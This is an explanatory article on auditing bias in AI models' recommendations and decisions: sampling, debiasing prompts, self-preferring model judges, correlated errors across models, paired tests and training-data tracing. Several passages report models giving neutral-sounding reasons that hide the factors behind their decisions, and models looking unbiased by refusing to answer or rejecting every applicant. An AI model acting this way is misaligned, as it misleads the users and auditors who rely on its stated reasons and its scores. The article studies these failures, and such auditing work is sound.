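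The model could also ask copies of itself the original question a thousand times and count the answers. If the city came up in 55% of them, the sampling error would be about plus or minus three percentage points. A single answer would not be enough. Pitenin, who repeated the Bali questions over seven days, concluded that one check of whether a venue appears measures mostly noise. The count would show how prominent the city is in the model's answers, but the model would also need a reference standard, such as the city's 12% share of new firms, to call that prominence a bias.

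This is a self-audit in the sense that the model runs it, but it provides the same evidence as an external audit. The model's access to its own internal state contributes nothing, because another model or a person with a short script could send the same thousand prompts and get the same count, within sampling error.

A model may be at a disadvantage when it tests itself, because it has to write the questions, classify the answers and choose the standard for judging them, and a skew from training can affect each choice. A model testing itself for favouritism towards American universities might write all its questions in English, compare its answers with a ranking based on reputation, and so find little bias. If someone else sets the questions and the standard in advance, it matters much less whether the model runs the test itself.

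A count of a model's answers includes only the options the model named, so an independent list is needed to find what is missing. Pitenin needed a full list of the venues to calculate how many the assistants never recommended, and asking the assistants more questions would not have produced that list.

Outside data can also show what kind of option a model favours. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) used Google Maps data to compare the restaurants recommended by three AI set-ups with local restaurants in general. The recommended restaurants were 0.93 to 1.21 standard deviations higher in number of reviews but only 0.22 to 0.35 higher in star rating. The set-up that relied on an open-weight model's memory leaned most towards heavily reviewed restaurants and least towards highly rated ones. A model with a search tool could make this comparison itself,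 but it would still need the data from Google Maps.

### Asking for less bias or more variety

Most users won't run a thousand prompts, but they can easily add an instruction to be fair. In earlier studies, such instructions largely removed racial and gender bias from simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the instructions but added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and the bias consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal this bias.

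Instructions meant to reduce a bias can increase or reverse it. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), two prompts asking for fairness increased racial bias in admissions decisions by 45% and 70%, and more than doubled it in hiring. More emphatic versions led the model to reject every job applicant, which closes the gap between groups but is useless to an employer. In the disputes that Christian and Mazor tested, GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.34 logits by default, but favoured the other party by 5.94 when told not to be sycophantic.

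A model can also appear less biased by declining to answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, used questions about people from different social groups. Some questions were answerable from the information given, and others were unanswerable, so the correct response was "unknown". One debiasing prompt raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 36% to 90%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 77% to 17%. The standard bias score improved for both kinds, because it leaves "unknown" answers out of its main calculation. A model giving advice could similarly avoid favouring any city by refusing to name one.

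*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested a range of debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a user would need to test their answers to find out.

Variety is easier to get. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that prompting reliably makes models' answers more varied. A simple prompt can be enough. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for all possible answers with verbalized sampling, which also asks for a probability for each answer. On simple questions, GPT-4o's first twenty answers covered 67% of the possibilities with the plain request and 62% with verbalized sampling.

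More variety doesn't necessarily bring in the neglected options, though. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, tested film recommendations against a public record of people's viewing preferences, counting the most-rated fifth of films as popular. When they asked for a "diverse" list, the model mostly suggested popular films from other genres. The share of niche films rose slightly, but the recommendations suited users less well. Explicitly asking the model to include less popular films helped somewhat more, but not enough for people with niche tastes. Giving the model data on how popular the films were and what each user tended to watch improved both balance and accuracy. This data gives the model information that the word "diverse" doesn't provide about which films it overlooks.

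### Models as judges of their own answers

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often have one model grade another's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether such judges favour their own work. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

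self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is 2. Because the calculation compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't score highly just for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, and its self-preference was only 0.97.

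All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest self-preference, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the weakest, at 0.32. The judges can't all have been right, because eight answers in a strict ranking have an average rank of 4.5 and, by these figures, the models gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4.

Obvious remedies had little effect. Removing the grading criteria left the average at 1.26, and revealing the authors' names lowered it by only 0.09. The judges therefore probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning, whether or not the author is named.

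A panel of people is a better standard than the other judges. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to score more than 5,000 answers from nine models, then estimated how many more points each model gave its own answers than the human scores would predict. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra points, two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses a panel of models as judges, found no strong pattern of self-preference. Self-preference is therefore common, but it varies with the judge and the task.

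Human scores are also needed to find a bias that all the judges share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may be more complete, or the judges may rank answers higher for length alone. If every judge does this to the same degree, comparing the judges with one another won't reveal it. A review by physicians could settle the question, but it was unfinished when Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues published.

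### Models as auditors of medical answers

In *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, Ansari, Fanous and colleagues asked a model directly to look for bias in 1,146 medical answers from GPT models. Clinicians had judged 72 of the answers biased because they contained identity-based discrimination or false stereotypes. The auditing model criticized each answer before deciding whether it was biased.

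When GPT-4o audited GPT-4's answers in this way, it caught 58% of the biased ones and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. Only 20 of GPT-4's 382 answers were biased, so one pass through them would yield about 12 correct flags and 38 false ones, and only 23% of the flags would be right. GPT-3.5 Turbo, checking answers from GPT-3.5, caught just 23% of the biased ones.

These figures average over five styles of prompt, and the results varied widely between them. When told to work through the material in manageable parts, GPT-4o caught every biased answer, and 87% of its flags were correct. With the other four prompts, only 16% to 21% of its flags were correct. The researchers could identify the best prompt because they had the clinicians' labels. Someone auditing unlabelled answers would not know which prompt to trust, and the best one here still needs testing on new material.

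Better models may close much of this gap, but the method checks for bias one reply at a time. A single reply can reveal a stereotype about a patient, but a recommendation of a famous city usually looks harmless, so an auditor who reads the replies one by one has no reason to flag it.

### Errors that models share

A model could instead compare its recommendations with those of other models. If they all name the same city, that is evidence against a shared bias only if the models make their mistakes independently.

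Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of recommending a city that doesn't deserve it. If their errors are independent, all three would recommend it 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a unanimous recommendation would be good evidence for the city. If they always make the same mistakes, all three would recommend it 20% of the time, and the second and third models would add no evidence.

Different language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also affect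 how models judge each other, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

A standard formula converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent opinions. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives overlapping training data as one possible explanation.

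*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, using daily stock recommendations collected from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. On the 189 occasions when all three rated the same stock, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by the formula the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. A majority vote of three independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

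The true agreement was probably lower, because Zhang left out any day on which one of the models gave "hold". DeepSeek alone gave "sell" in 27.5% of all its verdicts. The record also covers only 24 stocks, mostly in technology, which one person chose. And the high error correlation largely follows from the unanimity, since models that all give "buy" are right or wrong together. Even so, an investor who took the three verdicts as separate confirmations would have badly overestimated how much evidence there was.

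The restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues found a similar overlap in what models leave out. The five models omitted an average of 41.5% of the listed venues. If they had omitted venues independently, all five would have missed at most 1.2% of them (0.415⁵), but they all missed nearly a fifth. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of shared visibility biases in the online material that models learn from. However, the five models come from only three companies, so some of the overlap may reflect shared methods.

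Some of the agreement between models may also reflect good judgment, since competent advisers would all avoid a terrible restaurant. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline, and that models can agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a related objection to *Artificial Hivemind*, which counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed this threshold just because both answers responded to the same prompt. Pairs in the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of the measured convergence.

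Agreement between models is weak evidence that a recommendation is neutral. Models trained on similar text would agree on a city if it really were the best choice, but also if the text merely mentioned it too often. Disagreement can be more useful, especially between models with different training data. In *IssueBench*, for example, Qwen wrote unusually favourably about China's political system, so the models could not all be neutral, though this did not show which of them were biased.

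## Measuring bias from outside by comparing answers

An outside tester usually can't see a commercial model's training data or internal workings, but can ask the model thousands of questions. The tester can then compare the answers with the model's answers to slightly altered questions, with official statistics, or with a full list of what the model could have recommended. The same model can look biased in one of these comparisons and fair in another.

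### Two comparisons on the same job applications

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows how two comparisons differ. The researchers obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

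The researchers first tallied the ratings by group. Their measure, the adverse impact ratio, is the share of one group that a process selects divided by the share it selects of another group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. Under the US employment regulator's "four-fifths" rule, a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish ratios of this kind, but it does not require them to act on a bad ratio.

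With GPT-3.5's ratings, the result depended on the cut-off. If only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and at a cut-off of 3 the groups did about equally well. The estimates were imprecise, and a tally can't show whether a gap comes from bias in the model or from a real difference in qualifications between the groups.

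Gaebler and colleagues then ran a paired test, which social scientists call a correspondence experiment. They made eight versions of every application, covering four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar signals while keeping the qualifications the same. Any systematic difference in the ratings therefore had to come from those signals. Eight models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White ones. A later version of the audit covered 11 models, and Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the differences as often just a few percentage points. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that post-training meant to correct bias may have caused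 the differences, but the study did not test this.

A paired test can establish a causal effect only for the details that the tester changes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. A hiring model that was never given names would pass a test that changes only names, but it could still give applicants lower scores for jobs or phrases more common in one group.

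*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 10,000 social media posts by 1,000 people whose age, race, politics and other characteristics were known from a survey. The models repeatedly picked ten posts from pools of 100. Even when they saw only the text, the share of posts by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rejected ones. A likely reason is that all three models preferred news and social issues, which account for 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of posts by those under 25. When the models already had the text and engagement figures, telling them who the authors were changed the results little. Comparing chosen with rejected posts revealed a clear skew, but a paired test that changed only an author's stated age would probably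 have found almost no effect.

### Outside figures and invented users

Counts of a model's recommendations need a suitable outside figure for comparison, and a single measure can hide problems. In Shailya and colleagues' study of university recommendations, Llama scored a perfect 1 for how fully it represented Nigerian universities but only 0.08 for the reputation of the ones it named, so a test that only counted universities would have shown no problem.

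Matched benchmarks make the comparison fairer by using similar cases, as the test of AI salaries did. They remove only the differences that the tester thought to match on.

Tests with synthetic user profiles combine several of these methods. The tester invents users, varies who they are and what they want, and compares the recommendations with facts about the options. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to users who were Black, Hispanic, White or of no stated race. They used census data to check whether each model recommended a zip code more often to the groups that already make up a larger share of its residents.

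In all four cities, at least one model steered Black and White users towards areas where their own group is more common, and in three cities at least one did the same with Hispanic users. When users stated a preference, such as a short commute or a walkable neighborhood, the number of models that steered usually increased. Samad and colleagues suggest that the models interpret the same preference differently depending on the user's race. The results also varied by city, so finding no steering in Chicago would be weak evidence that there is none in Houston.

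Varying users' race and preferences independently helps separate their effects, which a single invented biography would mix together. But invented users state their race and preferences more plainly than most real users do, and the tester chooses which characteristics to vary.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

All of these tests require someone to suspect a factor in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step. They look for what they call unverbalized biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions although its written reasoning doesn't cite them. Their procedure needs only the model's answers and has five main steps:

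1. **Propose factors.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. Another model reads these 30 applications and suggests what might influence a decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. **Write the pairs.** For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes it. A further model checks whether the versions also differ in other ways. This check eliminated 42% of the candidate factors.
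3. **Count the flips.** The tested model decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision give no sign of an influence, so the test compares the number of flips in each direction. It begins with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at every stage, stopping early when the evidence is very strong or a factor has little chance of passing. This saves about a third of the cost.
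4. **Drop the factors that the model cites.** Another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and discards any factor cited as a justification in more than 30% of them. An earlier check on the original applications discards factors that the model routinely cites.
5. **Correct for many tests.** The usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, divided by the number of factors tested, becomes the threshold for each factor. With 30 to 190 factors per model, this gives thresholds between about 0.0016 and 0.0003.

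Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models this way on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the factors that passed every step in at least one model. An effect of 3 points means the model accepted 3 more applications in every 100 with one version than with the other.

| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
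|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Applicants with signs of being Black, mostly names | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
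| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

The religion result comes from Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude rejected one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either answer. Across all 2,500 pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

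Someone reading either answer alone would find a plausible financial argument. The influence of religion is visible only when the two answers are compared, so checking a model's stated reasons is a poor substitute for a paired test.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalize certain factors. The pipeline found 85% of the planted biases, always identified their direction correctly, and correctly dropped all those the model stated openly. They also repeated the loan test on a smaller Gemma model with five different random seeds, and found a gender bias in all five runs and a preference for good English in four.

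Dropping the factors that a model cites can mislead a reader who wants a complete list of biases. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases partly because it often mentions race and gender, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. A cited factor may influence a model's decisions as much as an uncited one, so an auditor who cares about the advice itself should report cited factors too.

A more basic limit is that the pipeline finds only factors in the input. If a user asks where to found a company and the model never names certain towns, there may be no detail in the request that causes the omission. For recommendations, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with some other measurement, such as a count of mentions. That could show whether a user's accent or income changes how often a model names a particular town. But someone would have to supply the town's name,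 and nobody thinks to count the towns that are most likely to be missing.

### When a difference is more than chance

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether one factor is present. In 910 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 60, the model approves only the version with the factor, and in the other 30, it approves only the version without it. The factor's effect on the approval rate is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

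If the factor made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the 90 flips would split roughly 45 to 45. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures the distance from an even split:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

The probability of getting a value of 10 or more by chance alone is about 0.0016. For a single planned test, that is good evidence of an effect. But if the tester tried 40 factors with a threshold of 0.05, two would pass on average even if none had an effect. The Bonferroni correction, which the pipeline also uses, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, so the result of 0.0016 fails.

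Failing the test doesn't show that the factor is harmless. One more flip would have been enough to pass, since 61 flips against 30 give a statistic of 10.56 and a probability of about 0.00115. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would have been 20, which passes easily.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job applications, identical except for a distinctively White or Black name. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points is smaller than in the invented example, but because the sample is so large, the McNemar statistic is about 186.

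Strict thresholds can cause tests on smaller samples to miss modest effects. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, at typical sample sizes, their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points, yet the effects they found average 3.4. They probably missed many effects of that size. Those they did find are also more likely to be overestimates, because a modest effect is more likely to pass the threshold when chance makes it look larger in the sample.

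*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), an audit of AI judges, points out that when a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changed ones is statistically significant. Almost every test would have found a bias if significance were the only criterion. The audit therefore also requires an effect above a minimum size, normally 5 changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Changing that minimum to 2 or 10 changed whether the audit found a bias in up to four of eight judges in some tests. Auditors therefore have to decide how large an effect counts as a bias, preferably before seeing the results.

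### A test for missing options

To find options that the model leaves out, a tester has to start from a list of the options instead of the model's answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user wants suggestions for a town to open a bakery in. The tester takes a list of towns from an official register and narrows it to 200 using an eligibility rule fixed in advance. The tester then starts 300 fresh conversations and asks the model for five towns in each, using several wordings of the request.

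If the model picked towns at random, each of the 200 towns would appear in 2.5% of answers. The chance that a given town never appeared in 300 answers would be 0.975³⁰⁰, or about 0.0005, so the expected number of missing towns would be 0.1. If 80 are missing, chance doesn't explain it. A town that the model named in 1% of answers would go unmentioned in all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate for any one missing town is probably below 1%, though no number of answers can prove that it is zero.

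The tester also has to recognize misspelled names, or a town that the model did recommend would count as missing. In the Bali study, Pitenin checked the extraction of venue names against two independent sets of annotations and found that it caught 99.1% of mentions. The most popular venue in that study received only 1.9% of recommendations, so a test that looked only for one dominant venue would have missed that most of the market was excluded.

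The next step is to compare the missing towns with the recommended ones on outside data, such as population, rents and the survival of local shops. Giving the model a list of eligible towns would then help show whether it lacks information about the missing ones or has it but doesn't recommend them. Even so, the model may have left out 80 towns because they are bad places for a bakery.

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) tested this without deciding what users should value. Lo invented 150 renters in New York City and gave three models a pool of 120 real listings for each renter. A recommendation counted as strictly dominated if the same pool contained a flat that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. Any renter who cares only about those three things would prefer the other flat, whatever weight they give to each.

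The models broke a stated requirement, such as the maximum rent, in only 1.8% of recommendations. But 39.0% of their recommendations were strictly dominated, compared with 55.1% of random picks. For the two OpenAI models, the better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper. An ordinary reader of the answers would not notice this, because every recommended flat looks acceptable until it is compared with the better one the model left out.

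Lo's records lacked the floor area of 39% of the flats, so some of the dominated ones may have been larger. The percentage also varied from 17.6% to 51.1% as Lo changed the size of the pool and the share of unsuitable flats, while the extra rent compared with the best available choices stayed between $518 and $564 a month. The extra rent is therefore the better figure to compare across tests.

The length of the list also affects the answers. When Lo showed only suitable flats, the cheapest appeared in 93.7% of answers if the list had ten flats and 53.5% if it had eighty. A tester who gives a model 200 towns at once may therefore cause some of the omissions. Repeating the test with shorter lists, in random order, would show how many omissions are due to the length of the list.

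### When the format changes the verdict

Audits of race and gender bias often contradict each other, sometimes about the same model. In one study cited in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but set lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering one candidate at a time.

Lukk suspected that the format of the question was responsible, and gave 14 models 600 requests for charitable aid in several formats. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests individually, but penalized some groups when they ranked requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among several people, the difference by race was $36 if the requests were otherwise identical, and $121 if the requests also described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious. The models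 may therefore show less bias when a test of bias is easy to recognize.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether the reversal in the direction of bias between rating and ranking extends to hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Five models handled 40,726 requests in which names signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the direction of bias did not reverse.

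A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 of a place in the medical rankings and recovered 0.48, but they could not reliably recover differences of 0.10 or less, the size in dispute. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in Lukk's study, 0.067 of a place, but they could not rule it out in lending or medicine. Black applicants still received slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure.

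The disagreement may come from the charity requests or from the rule about ties. When four applicants were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models declared a tie every time. They also tied every group of applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties on race aren't clear evidence that the models were hiding preferences. When asked openly what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. If an audit forbade ties, a model would have to rank identical applicants, and it might do so by their order in the list.

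Order had an effect even with ties allowed. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit verdicts reflect how the audit was constructed more than demographic bias. This slightly overstates their evidence, since the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. But an audit that always listed White applicants first could easily make an effect of position look like an effect of race. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), first place on a list of physicians was worth $11 per visit in the models' choices, about as much as a name that signalled a woman or minority physician ($7 to $14). The reasons the models gave mentioned neither list position nor these demographic signals.

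Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this kind of mistake themselves. After rewording the instructions, they seemed to find a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants. But the subsamples contained different applications for the two groups, and when they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Forced choices and rigid answer formats caused similar problems in the comparisons of countries and the political questionnaires.

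### Wording, interface and model version

Most paired tests signal race through names, which assumes that other signals would give the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and they also translated requests into African American English.

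The answers depended more on how race was signaled than on which race was signaled. The effects of the Black and White versions of the same type of signal correlated at about 0.98, while the effects of different types of signal for the same race correlated at only about 0.66. Tests using names or earlier conversations showed little or no racial bias, while tests using dialect or explicit statements often showed some. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A test that uses only names can therefore miss that a model treats people differently because of how they write.

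The wording of the task can also have a large effect. When Pagan and colleagues asked for "popular" posts, the models under-represented authors aged 65 and over by 1.7 points, but when they asked for "controversial" posts, the models over-represented the same group by 11.5 points. By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues rephrased their hiring instructions several times, and the general pattern persisted. A tester can't know in advance whether rewording a given task will change the results much.

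Open requests and fixed lists may also give different results. Lo had models recommend flats from a fixed list, varying the renters' names and whether they disclosed a housing voucher, and 47 of 48 planned comparisons showed no significant difference. Samad and colleagues found racial steering when models could name any zip code. Lo also used newer models and different signals of identity, so comparing the two audits doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Lo warns against applying the fixed-list result to open-ended searches, where stereotypes have more room to affect a model's recommendations.

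Nearly all of these studies reach the models through a programming interface, while most people use an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps on average. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the programming interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). The largest gap was on a test that presents a dispute and then its mirror image, where Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side both times more often in the app, by 28.4 points.

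Copying the apps' hidden instructions, as far as outsiders know them, did not close the accuracy gap between the apps and the programming interface. The companies may also run slightly different models in the two places, which Wang and colleagues could not check. Either way, results from the programming interface may not describe what users see. Testing the app also has a drawback, Lo explains, because if the app omits a cheap flat, the tester can't tell whether the model left it out or the search tool never found it.

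Models also change under the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies do not announce many of their updates, so an audit repeated a few months later may test a different model. Deliberate upgrades can even reverse a result. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names.

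They interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably due to changes in post-training. But they tested only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 slightly favoured women and minorities. The two teams may have used different versions, since Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 and Gaebler and colleagues used a snapshot from January 2024. The tasks also differed. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word decision on a short profile, while Gaebler and colleagues had the model summarize a full application before rating it. Running both formats on both versions would show which difference matters, if OpenAI still offers both versions.

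## Tracing a bias to the training data and the model's internals

Comparing answers can show that a model keeps recommending the same city, but not why. The cause could be the number of articles about the city, what those articles say about it, or something in post-training. Anyone with access to the training corpus can start by counting the articles about the city.

### Counting phrases in trillions of words

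Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus once in advance. Take the seven-word text "go to Austin or go to Boston". The tool lists the text that begins at each word and sorts the list alphabetically:

1. Austin or go to Boston
2. Boston
3. go to Austin or go to Boston
4. go to Boston
5. or go to Boston
6. to Austin or go to Boston
7. to Boston

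All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. "Go to" begins entries 3 and 4, so it occurs twice. To find the first matching entry, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that entry, and repeats. It finds the last matching entry the same way. Each search takes only about 40 halvings in a list of a trillion entries.

Computer scientists call this sorted list a suffix array. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one for 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 35 terabytes at seven bytes per token. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the text and its index together to 44% of the original text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. The indexing took the equivalent of 50 days on one large server. Compression slows searches, but counting a phrase of up to ten characters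 still takes less than half a second.

These tools count strings of letters, which is an unreliable way to count mentions of a person, place or thing. Writers also call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and "Buffalo" often means the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels the mentions in English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing that each refers to. Searching by label beat searching by string for 66% to 80% of the names tested. As the searches returned more passages, over 97% of the label results stayed correct, but the figure for string searches fell as low as 27%.

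Labelling a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At that rate, the same processors would need more than 17 years to label the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo 2 models. Counting explicit names is still useful, because Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learn facts better from text that names things explicitly.

A count of a city's mentions includes passages that don't recommend it. The same index can retrieve the passages, so a tester could sample a few hundred for each city and classify which ones recommend it. That would help show whether the model amplifies the bias in its training text or only reproduces it.

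### Matching an answer to training text

A tester can also start from a model's answer and look for matching text in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur there word for word. It keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, including those used in post-training, in about 4.5 seconds.

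Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer. If a model recommends Austin as "a great place to start a company", the tool may find that phrase in an article about Denver. Even ten matching articles about Austin would be weak evidence that they caused the recommendation if there were just as many about cities the model never recommends.

The method also works poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source. Each new name breaks the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share. A preference that a model picked up from thousands of differently worded articles would be at least as hard to trace this way.

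### Estimating what a document contributed

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. These use gradients. The gradient of a text is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the change in the model's loss on that text if the parameter increased slightly. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one usually makes the other more probable. The influence of a document z on an answer a is

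I(z, a) = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g is the gradient and H is a matrix describing how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.

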